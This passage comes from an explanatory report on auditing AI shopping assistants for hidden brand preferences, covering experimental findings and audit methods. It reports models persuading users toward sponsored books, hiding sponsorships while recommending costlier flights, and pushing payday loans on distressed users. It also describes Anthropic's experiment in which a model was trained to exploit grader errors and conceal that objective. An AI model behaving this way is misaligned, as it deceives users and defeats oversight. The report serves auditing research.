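| Real brand with an invented product, compared with an invented brand and product | 0.30 positions better |
| A less popular real brand, compared with an invented one, both with an invented product | 0.19 positions better |
| A more popular real brand, compared with a less popular one, both with an invented product | 0.05 positions better, not significant |

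The page ranked 3.21 on average with its real names and 3.65 with invented ones. Recognition by the model improved a brand's rank, but among recognised brands, greater popularity made no clear difference. Rewriting the page without changing any facts improved its rank by only about 0.02 positions, so a new brand could not have closed the gap that way.

Popularity did matter when the models had to name brands themselves. In a separate audit of 19,200 answers, Monaco and colleagues found that GPT, Gemini and Perplexity mentioned the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Letting the models search the web did not reduce this tendency, but adding a short description of the buyer did somewhat, perhaps because it gave the model a budget or a level of experience to match. An auditor who tests only requests without context may therefore overestimate how often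 users see the most popular brands.

This can be reconciled with Parikh's finding that models pick specialist brands over market leaders, because models can mention a brand much more often than they choose it. In Parikh's test, the best-known brand appeared in 83% of the models' lists of recommendations but was the final pick in only 31% of cases.

Open models from the United States, Europe and China also favoured brands from their own region in research cited by Monaco and colleagues, although stating the user's location could change the ranking. As with popularity, brands from a developer's home market might benefit without the developer intending it.

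### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and in October The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026, updated in August) states that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The ads are labelled and appear separately from the answer. At the US launch, they were shown to Free and Go users but not to Plus or Pro subscribers.

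The system that selects the ads responds to what users write. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a language model that interprets the chat and proposes ads, separately from the system that writes the reply. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), this model interprets the user's intent over several messages.

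A need cue can change the ad without changing the answer. Someone who asks for headphones as a treat might get the usual recommendation with an ad for a luxury pair below it. An auditor should record the ad and the answer separately, since a screenshot that mixes them could make an ordinary ad look like a biased answer.

OpenAI's statements describe the intended design but are not an independent test of it. An outside auditor could ask the same questions on tiers with and without ads and compare the answers. If the answers differed, the auditor would still have to check that both tiers used the same model and settings.

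### Sponsored products inside the answer

Promotion has a much larger effect when the assistant itself persuades the user. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each participant chose a book from a real catalogue, either through a search page or by talking to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

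The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were also no better on average than the others.

| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
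| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias were given a zero. Most participants scored zero. In the third condition, only 22% of participants reported any bias, but about 80% of the books they identified were sponsored.

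The move from search to chat explains little of the increase. Putting sponsored books first in a chat produced a rate of 26.8%, which did not differ significantly from the rate in search. Persuasion by the model added another 34 percentage points.

Labels and a warning lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points. The difference was not significant, but the standard errors are compatible with a reduction of about 12 points. More than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book after being told about the promotion.

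Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. After participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions and by 1.2 points under search. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book after persuasion changed their mind, which suggests that some people would not have endorsed the influence if they had known about it.

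Salvi and colleagues told the models to promote products within the conversation, whereas OpenAI says ChatGPT's ads stay outside the answer, so the 61.2% does not estimate the effect of those ads.

### Sponsored flights and the user's wealth

An operator may be able to get a model to recommend sponsored products just by stating a preference for them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant and asked them to favour sponsoring airlines, without making this a firm rule. Each model could recommend a sponsored flight or a non-sponsored one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The average rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

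The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial. A learnt preference for one airline would therefore favour the sponsored flight in some trials and the other flight in others, and would cancel out over many trials. A consistent preference for the sponsored flight, whichever airline runs it, must come from the operator's instructions.

Details about the user changed the size of the paid preference. The models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users whose requests suggested a privileged background and 48.6% of the time to disadvantaged users. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by 17.5 points for privileged users but did not change significantly for disadvantaged ones.

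Wu and colleagues modelled this trade-off with a version of the logit formula:

log-odds of the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is its sensitivity to the cost for the user, and γ is its sensitivity to what the company earns. In an invented example, α is 0.5, β is 4, the sponsored flight costs $700 more and commission has no effect. For a user with $2,000, the log-odds are 0.5 − 4 × (700/2,000) = −0.9, so the model recommends the sponsored flight 29% of the time. For a user with $100,000, the cost term is close to zero and the rate is 62%.

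The models generally responded more to the user's wealth than to the commission. A replication in *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points.

The sponsorship gives the model a reason to recommend the expensive flight, and the user's inferred budget determines how often it does so. An auditor who compared only rich and poor users would find that the assistant treats the two groups differently and might blame a stereotype about wealth. The auditor would need to remove the sponsorship to see how much of the gap remained.

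When a user asked for a non-sponsored airline and the model suggested a sponsored alternative, it didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. However, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the replies, and Maier and colleagues found that such figures depend heavily on which model does the judging. For one set of 1,000 replies, the share recorded as hiding a sponsorship was 33% with GPT-4o and 5% with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

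When Wu and colleagues added an operator instruction to serve only the customer, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. An outsider who saw only those answers would probably guess that the operator had told the models to put sponsors first.

### What did the neutral table achieve?

Maier and colleagues tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their request. The test covered ten open models and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

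| Added to the user's request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request combines the table with a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule alone reduced the rate to 2.4% in the open models, so the table can account for little of the drop, although the paper's title attributes the drop to it. Nobody tested a table without the rule. The result shows that a clear criterion can override a mild instruction from the operator. This is useful for someone who wants the cheapest flight, but less so for someone choosing headphones, because the cheapest pair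 may not be the best.

The sentences about price are also need cues, so even an assistant with no sponsors should recommend a cheaper flight after reading them. A drop in sponsored recommendations is therefore not enough to show that the operator was promoting anything.

Some users cannot protect themselves by comparing prices. When Maier and colleagues told the same models to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials with a user in financial distress, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

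### How Distill to Detect amplifies a planted preference

A paid preference usually disappears when an auditor removes the operator's instructions, but a planted one stays in the model. The planted preference may also appear only on one topic, such as soft drinks, so an auditor who doesn't know the topic may never ask about it.

*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) measures such a preference with two rates. The preference rate is the share of answers that mention the favoured option across 50 questions on the topic, and the leakage rate is the same share across 60 unrelated questions. A topic-only preference has a high preference rate and an ordinary leakage rate. Calculating either rate requires knowing the favoured option in advance, so the researchers developed a method that works without this knowledge.

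The method relies on small traces. Training a model to prefer Fanta slightly changes the probabilities it assigns to words even in answers about other subjects. These changes are usually too small to affect the text, but a comparison with the original model can pick them up. It works as follows:

1. The auditor obtains the suspect model and the original model from which someone made it.
2. The auditor freezes the original model, so that its parameters cannot change, and attaches a small adapter called a cartridge. This is a set of trainable values that the model processes as if they came from a short text before every prompt. It has about 4 million values, compared with 3 billion parameters in the model.
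3. Both models process 5,000 ordinary prompts that have nothing to do with the preference.
4. The auditor adjusts the cartridge until the original model's probabilities resemble those of the suspect model.
5. An auditing agent, a language model that questions other models and looks for odd behaviour, examines the adapted model.

The fourth step minimizes this loss function:

loss = average over prompts x of D(P_suspect(· | x) ‖ P_adapted(· | x))

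D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over outputs y of P(y) × ln(P(y) ÷ Q(y))

Suppose there are only two possible outputs. The suspect model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the adapted model gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8), or about 0.02. It falls to zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

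The cartridge helps with auditing because it is too small to copy everything in the suspect model. A perfect copy would be no easier to audit than the suspect itself. Talaei and colleagues divide the difference between the two models into a consistent part, which pushes towards the same words on many prompts, and many scattered changes. On unrelated prompts, the scattered changes can offset the consistent part and hide the preference. A small adapter copies the consistent part first because doing so reduces the loss most.

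In an invented example, the planted preference raises the log-probability of "Fanta" by 1.0 on an unrelated prompt and the scattered changes lower it by 0.8, so the suspect model shows a net increase of only 0.2. If the cartridge copies all of the planted preference but only a quarter of the scattered changes, the increase is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, four times as large. An adapter with enough capacity to copy everything would show the same 0.2 increase as the suspect model.

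Two results support this account. For a planted preference for owls, the eight most important components of the difference contained 86% of the preference but only 51% of the total change. Among cartridges equivalent to 4–64 tokens of text, the 16-token one worked best. Smaller ones captured too little of the preference, and larger ones began to copy the changes that hid it.

The researchers ran 30 sessions with each of two auditing agents, Petri and AuditBench Investigator. The table shows how often each agent identified the planted preference. They report the AuditBench results only for Llama.

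| Model and planted preference | Petri, before and after | AuditBench Investigator, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Fanta | 33%, 100% | 17%, 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, owls | 37%, 70% | 13%, 30% |
| Qwen3 4B, Fanta | 8%, 47% | – |
| Qwen3 4B, owls | 12%, 40% | – |

The researchers then trained the Llama model that had the owl preference on mathematics problems, and Petri still identified the preference in 28 of 30 sessions.

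Limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation, however. LoRA, another kind of adapter, also learned to prefer Fanta, but Petri never detected the preference in more than 47% of sessions, even with very small LoRA adapters. Talaei and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the cartridge acts like a hidden prompt, and they had created the preference from a prompt. The method might therefore do worse against a preference planted in another way, and they expect some kinds of planting to spread the change too widely for a small adapter to concentrate it.

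The method also requires the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities, which is more access than most auditors have, since many companies provide only text through an interface. A company that hires a contractor to customize an open model could use the method, but a shopper or journalist who suspects ChatGPT could not. Both models tested were small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, so the method's performance on leading models is unknown.

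A positive result would not show that anyone planted the preference, because the method looks for differences between two versions of a model, and ordinary training creates those too. An auditor who compared a model before and after preference optimization might find that it had come to favour Brooks or pesto. Talaei and colleagues note that such preferences can be an unintended result of standard training. The method would also miss a preference that was already in the original model, whoever put it there.

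### What access to the training data adds

An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 suggests how much the training data can help. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the systems that grade AI answers. They invented 52 errors, such as a tendency to score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The model learned about the errors from fictional documents, practised exploiting 47 of them, and learned not to reveal this when questioned.

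Four teams who knew none of this had to find out why the model behaved oddly.

| Team | Access | Result | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters and training data | Found the cause | 1.5 |
| 2 | Parameters and training data | Found the cause | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters and training data, but used only conversations and the data | Found the cause | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations only | Did not find the cause | More than 70 |

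The third team's success indicates that the data mattered more than the parameters. The team got the model to mention reward models and a study from Oxford, and could then search the training data for those words. The fourth team also noticed strange behaviours, but could not rule out that somebody had trained the model directly on each one. The training data could have settled this, because it contained no demonstrations of some of those behaviours, which the model had generalized from the documents.

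The comparison exaggerates how much data access would help in practice. Only one in 10,000 documents in the main collection described the invented errors, but those documents stated the errors outright, so they were easy to recognize once found. The teams also differed in size and experience, and four teams are too few for a reliable comparison. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to keep its objective secret, which may have made the fourth team's task unrealistically hard.

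Searching the training data would be less useful for detecting a preference that no document states. Parikh found almost no brand examples in the data that apparently taught OLMo to recommend different brands, and someone who planted a preference might not leave obvious examples either. Finding no such examples therefore does not rule out that a developer planted a preference.

### Why behaviour alone cannot establish intent

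Suppose an audit finds that adding "this is a treat" to a prompt makes an assistant recommend brand A more often. The example below uses invented weights for two models that produce this result for different reasons.

| | Responsive model | Model with a planted preference |
|---|---|---|
| Brand A without the treat sentence | 55% | 55% |
| Effect of the treat sentence | Each of A's 10 extra quality points counts 0.1 more | The name of brand A counts 1.0 more |
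| Brand A with the treat sentence | 77% | 77% |

In both models, the sentence raises the log-odds of choosing brand A by 1.0. The responsive model would show the same increase for any product of equal quality, while the other model would show it only for brand A. An auditor who always tests the same two products therefore cannot tell the models apart.

Swapping the brand names could distinguish these two models, but not a planted preference from a learnt one. If one developer deliberately trained a model to favour brand A after the word "treat", and another ended up with the same parameters by accident, their models would give the same answers to every prompt, so no test of behaviour, however large, could show which developer had intended the result.

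Behaviour is still evidence of intent, but it is weak evidence if models without a planted preference often behave the same way. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 models have a planted preference. A behavioural test finds a topic-only preference in 9 of those 10, but also in 297 of the other 990, so only 3% of the 306 flagged models have a planted preference. Investigators then search company records and find a plan to promote the brand in 5 of the 10 planted cases and 1 of the other 990. When they find such a plan, the preference is planted in five cases out of six. The records search detects fewer planted preferences than the behavioural test, but its findings are stronger evidence because it produces far fewer false positives.

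The relevant records for a paid preference are the operator's instructions and its contracts with sellers. For a planted preference, they include training examples written to favour the brand, the instructions given to their writers, and payments from the seller. Intermediate versions of the model can show when the preference appeared, and so which team and data to examine.

A developer might also discover a learnt preference and keep it because it is profitable. From then on the preference is there by choice, even though nobody planted it. Dated internal test results could show when the developer knew about it.

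## Which experiments from consumer research can tell these causes apart?

If an assistant recommends brand A more often after a cue, the auditor needs to know whether the model responded to the product's features or its name. Consumer researchers have the same problem with people, because shoppers see the brand, price and features together. They solve it by varying each one separately. With some changes, the same experiments work on language models and can rule out several causes, though not all.

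### Conjoint experiments

Marketing researchers have used conjoint analysis since the 1970s. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, trace its theory to the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who argued that people value a product for its attributes. Green and Rao then brought the method into marketing. Respondents rated complete product descriptions, and researchers used the ratings to estimate each feature's part-worth, the amount it added to a product's value. But people don't normally rate products when they shop, so Louviere and Woodworth had respondents choose from small sets instead. Respondents don't have to see every possible product, which would mean 1,024 pairs of headphones if there were five attributes with four levels each.

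In the version that matters here, chance decides the attributes of every product. The usual summary of the results is the average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as the average change in the probability of choosing a product when one attribute changes. For sweat resistance, it is:

effect = average over all other attributes of [P(chosen | sweat-resistant) − P(chosen | not sweat-resistant)]

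Suppose a model chooses headphones 62% of the times they appear if they are sweat-resistant and 38% if they are not, an effect of 24 percentage points. Because sweat resistance was assigned at random, the sweat-resistant headphones are, on average, no cheaper than the others and no more likely to be brand A.

An average can hide that an attribute matters more in some situations, so researchers also estimate conditional effects. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes this as holding some attributes fixed while averaging over the rest. If sweat resistance is worth 24 points with a plain request and 50 points when the user mentions outdoor running, the 26-point difference is an interaction between the cue and the attribute. Sun and colleagues estimated such interactions for the treat sentence. A preference for brand A that appears only after a cue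 would be an interaction between the cue and the name.

The method assumes that earlier choices don't affect later ones and that the order of the products makes no difference. An auditor can satisfy the first assumption by starting a new conversation for every choice. But product order often does affect language models' choices, so the auditor has to randomize the order and estimate its effect too.

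### A marketplace with random attributes

Allouah and colleagues applied this design to AI shoppers in 2025, using the shuffled grid of eight products with random prices and ratings. In every trial, they put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four randomly chosen products, an "Overall Pick" tag on one of the others, and a low-stock tag on another.

The table converts their estimated weights into percentages. It shows how often each model would choose a product after one change, if it chose the product 10% of the time before.

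| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price 10% lower | 12% | 12% | 12% |

GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini all favoured cheaper and better-rated products, but moving a product to the top row helped it more than a 10% discount did. GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, while Claude and Gemini chose products there less often than products in the rightmost column.

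Assigning the tags at random also separates the effect of a sponsored tag from the effect of position. In a real shop, a seller who pays for a sponsored listing usually gets both the tag and a better position. The tag alone slightly reduced a product's chances, so any benefit from a sponsored listing would have to come from the position.

Telling the models not to be influenced by position reduced the weight of the top row but didn't eliminate it. The weight fell from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude, from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.66 to 0.42 for Gemini. Adding that the user was price-sensitive changed the other weights much more. Claude's price weight more than tripled, GPT-4.1's rose almost sixfold, and the "Overall Pick" tag lost nearly all its influence on both. One sentence about the user can change how much a shop's label counts without mentioning the label.

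The estimates apply only to the model versions that the researchers tested. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, one Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, even though the products on the page stayed the same. An auditor who compared an assistant before and after such an update might wrongly suspect its operator of promoting a rival.

Position may also matter less for newer models that reason for longer. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected choices mainly at lower reasoning effort. However, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. An auditor should therefore record which products an agent looked at as well as which one it chose.

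*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) fitted a similar model to the choices of 28 language models between real New York hotels, and found that the weights are hard to compare across language models. Five nearly always chose the first hotel, so their preferences could not be measured. Among the others, those with a large weight for price tended to have a large weight for review scores too, because the logit formula gives larger weights for everything to a language model that chooses more consistently. Dividing the review-score weight by the price weight removes this effect. The result values an extra point on a ten-point review scale at $107 per night for GPT-5.4 and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

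### The name-swap test

Suppose a user mentions outdoor running, and the model chooses between two pairs of headphones, one that resists sweat and one with a longer battery life. When the sweat-resistant pair is labeled brand A and the other brand B, the model chooses brand A 80% of the time. The auditor then swaps only the names, and the model chooses brand A 40% of the time.

In log-odds, these rates are 1.39 and −0.41. Brand A benefits from both its name and the sweat resistance in the first arrangement. In the second, it has the same name, but the sweat resistance now counts for brand B:

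name effect + attribute effect = 1.39

name effect − attribute effect = −0.41

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives a name effect of 0.49. Subtracting them and halving gives an attribute effect of 0.90. If the products were equally good, the name alone would lead the model to choose brand A 62% of the time. If the names were equally attractive, the model would choose the sweat-resistant pair 71% of the time. An auditor who had seen only the first arrangement could not have told how much of the 80% was due to the name and how much to the attribute.

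The auditor then repeats the test without the running cue. The table shows two results that could follow, with invented numbers.

| | A chosen when it names the sweat-resistant pair | A chosen after the exchange | Name effect | Attribute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the running cue | 80% | 40% | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| No cue, standing preference | 66% | 58% | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| No cue, preference set off by the cue | 54% | 46% | 0 | 0.16 |

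If the model has a standing preference, the name effect is the same whether or not the user mentions running. If that cue triggers the preference, the name effect appears only when the cue is present. In both cases, the cue makes sweat resistance count for much more, which is what a runner would want.

Kireyev's point about consistency implies that a name effect can grow under the cue for another reason. A model told what the headphones are for may choose more consistently, which increases every weight, including the name's. The auditor can check this by also varying the price. If the cue doubles the weights of both the name and the price, the name has not become more important relative to price. However, greater consistency could not turn a name effect of zero into one of 0.49.

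The equations also assume that a name adds the same amount to either product. This may be wrong, because a claim of sweat resistance could be more believable from a brand known for sports equipment. Two arrangements cannot reveal this, so the auditor can add two sets of trials in which only the names differ, one where both pairs are sweat-resistant and one where neither is. If the name effect is larger in one set than in the other, the name changes how the model judges the feature.

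The name effect can also depend on product quality. In the tests with skincare brands, Chu and Hou found that a familiar name helped most when a product's specifications were middling, and made no difference when they were clearly good or bad. The interaction between brand and quality explained 1.9% of the variation in rankings, more than brand alone. An auditor who tested only clearly superior products could miss the preference for familiar names.

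In shops with pictures, swapping the names in the text isn't enough to tell the causes apart. *Seeing Like a Shopper* compared models' preferences among products photographed on a shelf with their preferences among the same products in a written list. The agreement was only 0.56 to 0.60, evidence that the packaging influenced the models in ways the names did not.

### Invented brands and reference models

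The name effect of 0.49 compares brand A with brand B, so it could come from an advantage for A or a disadvantage for B. To find out, the auditor can replace brand B with invented names, using many of them because any single one might sound sporty or cheap. The auditor can also compare other real brands with the invented names. If they all gain about as much over the invented names as brand A does, the model probably favours familiar names in general.

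A model could favour brand A only after the running cue without anyone having planned it, if the text it learnt from often linked the brand with running. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) tested six models and found that interest in a brand on Google was the best predictor of how prominently they recommended it. Some large brands were missing when the request named only a product category, but could appear once the prompt described the consumer's goals and constraints.

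A name can also stand in for a fact that the auditor did not control for. In Kireyev's test, GPT-5.4 strongly favoured Wyndham hotels, with a weight of 2.17 relative to independent hotels of similar price and quality. When Kireyev also controlled for neighbourhood, the weight fell to 1.23. Part of what looked like brand preference was a preference for certain parts of New York. The rest may have been a learnt association, but Kireyev notes that behaviour alone cannot show where it came from.

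A reference model is another model given the same test. If it shows no preference for brand A, the suspect model's preference looks unusual. But two models can easily share a preference that nobody planted. In Parikh's test, for example, models from different companies mostly switched to the same new brands.

In Kireyev's hotel test, by contrast, preferences for particular chains were almost unrelated between models, with an average correlation of 0.08 for models from the same company and 0.09 for models from different companies. The two studies measured different things, since Parikh's models had to name a brand themselves and Kireyev's chose between detailed descriptions. Together they show that an auditor can't tell whether a preference was planted just by checking whether another model shares it. An auditor should at least use several reference models, to learn how much models not under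 suspicion differ.

### Placebo and graded cues

A placebo cue gives the model no reason to change its recommendation. For the running test, it could be "I am ordering this from my laptop." If this sentence raises brand A's share as much as the running cue does, the model is probably responding to the presence of an extra sentence.

Buecheler and colleagues compared sellers' claims with placebo sentences. To GPT-4o, a sentence with no content was worth 1.1% of the price, one neutral sentence set against another was worth 0.9%, and the best-seller claim was worth 12.9%. Placebos need testing too. Jev, the model that gives probabilities instead of text, tended to avoid products with the neutral filler sentence, so the filler was not a fair comparison for that model. An irrelevant claim can also count against a product. In 144 trials at equal prices, Jev never chose a coffee machine recommended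 by "audio experts".

A stricter placebo repeats the words of the cue but negates the need, as in "I never use headphones for outdoor running." A model responding to the need should now give sweat resistance little weight, whereas one responding to the phrase "outdoor running" might still favour brand A.

Graded cues express the same need at different strengths, for example by saying that the user runs once a month, once a week or every day. If the attribute effect rises with the amount of running, the model is probably weighing the need. If the name effect jumps at the first mention of running and then stays the same, the pattern fits a preference triggered by a word.

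A jump alone is weak evidence, because ordinary models produce jumps too. For coffee machines, four increasingly strong sales claims were worth 1.1%, 1.8%, 15.0% and 21.4% with GPT-4o. The claims also differed in several ways at once, including the number of customers and words such as "best-selling". Changing only the number of runs per week would make the steps easier to interpret.

### Checking what the model inferred

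Consumer researchers often ask participants what they inferred from a cue. For example, after reading the treat sentence, participants could estimate the buyer's budget and say how much the buyer cares about sound. If the cue changed only the budget estimates, beliefs about how much the buyer cares about sound are less likely to explain the change in choice.

A researcher studying people has to ask for the estimates before or after the choice, and either order can affect the answers. An auditor can avoid this problem with a model by sending the same prompt in two separate conversations, asking for a recommendation in one and the estimates in the other. Asking a model to explain its own recommendation is less useful, because models often produced false denials that race had influenced their recommendations.

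An inference check doesn't show that the model used what it inferred. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, the commercially hosted models could read the price of nearly every product, but price didn't affect their choices unless the prompt gave the shopper a budget. So the auditor has to follow the check with an intervention, such as stating the same budget in both prompts.

### Together or one at a time

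The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that people can reverse their preferences when they see two products together instead of one at a time. In the best-known example, one music dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, while the other has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the new-looking one offered more, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Hsee argues that this happens because the number of entries is hard to judge without a comparison, whereas a torn cover is obviously bad.

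A brand name could work like the torn cover. A shopper who sees only one pair of headphones may not know whether an IPX4 water-resistance rating is good, but will recognize the brand. The name could then matter more when the products appear separately, even if the shopper doesn't especially like the brand. A preference that only breaks ties should instead matter most when similar products appear side by side. Neither explanation would easily account for a name effect of similar size in both formats.

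To evaluate products separately, a model must rate each one, or give the highest price the user should pay for it, in a new conversation. Telling the model to judge each item separately does not have the same effect. In its joint-evaluation test, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) listed all the gambles in one prompt and told the models to treat each as an independent choice, but the models could still compare the gambles. A model has been trained on text about many other headphones, so it may need such comparisons less than a person does, and Hsee's reversal may not occur in the same cases.

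### Could the subject have guessed the purpose?

People who guess what an experiment is about may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Researchers can make the purpose harder to guess by varying many attributes at once, as in a conjoint experiment, and can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was testing. Researchers can also tell one group that they expect brand A to do well and another that they expect it to do badly. If these explicit hints barely change participants' choices, participants' own guesses about the purpose are unlikely to explain the result.

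Auditors can ask the model the question about purpose in a separate conversation, so that it doesn't affect the model's choices. The question should be open-ended, because models often picked "a test of fairness" from a list even when the prompt wasn't testing fairness. Hints are harder to interpret with models than with people, because developers train models to follow instructions, and a model may treat "we expect brand A to do well" as a request to choose it. A small change after a hint is therefore reassuring, but a large one doesn't show that the model had guessed the purpose without the hint. Explaining the whole design to the model can also remove the behaviour the auditor wants to measure.

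### How large is the sample?

A researcher can learn something about a population from a thousand people's answers, but learns mostly about the prompt from a thousand answers one model gives to it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it pseudoreplication to analyse the model's answers as if they came from independent participants.

*The Granularity Gap*, an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, shows how much this can matter. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) analysed 8,830 answers, but the same 350 prompts recurred across models and conditions, about 25 times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. A standard formula gives the loss of information:

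design effect = 1 + (answers per prompt − 1) × correlation

The result here is about 5.1, so the 8,830 answers carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones, and the published intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide. The main effects kept their direction in an analysis that accounted for the repeated prompts.

The running test has the same weakness. With 100 answers for each arrangement of the names, the estimated name effect is 0.49, with a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.81. More answers would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still apply only to those two pairs of headphones and that wording.

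The value of a claim can vary widely with the product and the wording. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials but used only six product pairs in each category. For GPT-4o, the best-seller claim for headphones was worth 10% with one pair and more than 26% with another. In a separate test, they rewrote one product description in twelve ways without changing the facts, and the combined value of its best-seller and scarcity claims ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%.

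The language of a prompt can also affect a model's choices. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) translated 18 moral dilemmas from Korean into English, and the probability of a given choice changed by about 0.20 on average across eight models. An auditor can find out which details of a prompt matter by testing them in every combination. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) does this with ten or eleven edits to wording and formatting plus a change in price, which requires 2,048 or 4,096 versions of each prompt.

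The opposite mistake is to use many prompts but take only one answer from each. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that the difference between two prompts then includes random variation between answers, which can make wording look more important than it is. An auditor collecting 2,000 answers per arrangement would do better to use 40 product pairs, with five wordings of each pair and ten answers to each wording, than to ask only about one pair. The auditor should then calculate the interval from the variation between product pairs. The auditor also needs to sample models, but testing a handful supports conclusions only about those models.

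### One protocol

There is no correct answer to which headphones a user should buy, so the first step in an audit is to check whether the model's choices make sense. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, take such checks from economists who ask people what they would pay for public goods such as clean water. Willingness to pay should respond to income and to how much of the good is offered, and demand should fall as the price rises. Alexander and Kling tested six models. Two older ones failed the most basic check at a household income of $75,000, while the two newest passed all the checks that could be scored.

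The steps then run from the cheapest to the ones that need the most access:

1. Show the products in both orders, confirm that the model responds to price and quality, and insert a bias of known size to check that the audit can detect it.
2. Compare the cue with no cue and with placebo cues, across many products and wordings.
3. Exchange the brand names, with and without the cue.
4. Replace the brands with invented names and other real brands, and repeat the test on several reference models.
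5. Ask what the model inferred from the cue in separate conversations, then state the inferred trait in both prompts.
6. Remove the operator's instructions and the sellers' claims, or attach them to a different brand.
7. If a name effect remains, examine the training records and, where the original model is available, use a method such as Distill to Detect.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for steps 2 to 6 when brand A gains after the running cue. The last two columns apply to both learnt and planted preferences.

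| Test | Useful response | Stereotype | Operator promotes A after the cue | Standing preference for A | Preference for A set off by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the cue | Useful features count more | Features linked to the group count more | A's name counts more | A's name counts the same | A's name counts more |
| Exchange the names under the cue | Choice follows the features | Choice mostly follows the features | Choice tends to follow A's name | Choice tends to follow A's name | Choice tends to follow A's name |
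| Exchange the names without the cue | No name effect | No name effect | No name effect | Same name effect | No name effect |
| Test other real brands | No brand gains | Brands linked to the group may gain | Only A gains | Other familiar brands may gain | Other brands linked to running may gain |
| State the inferred trait in both prompts | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks | Little change | Little change | Little change |
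| Remove the operator's instructions | No change | No change | Name effect disappears | No change | No change |

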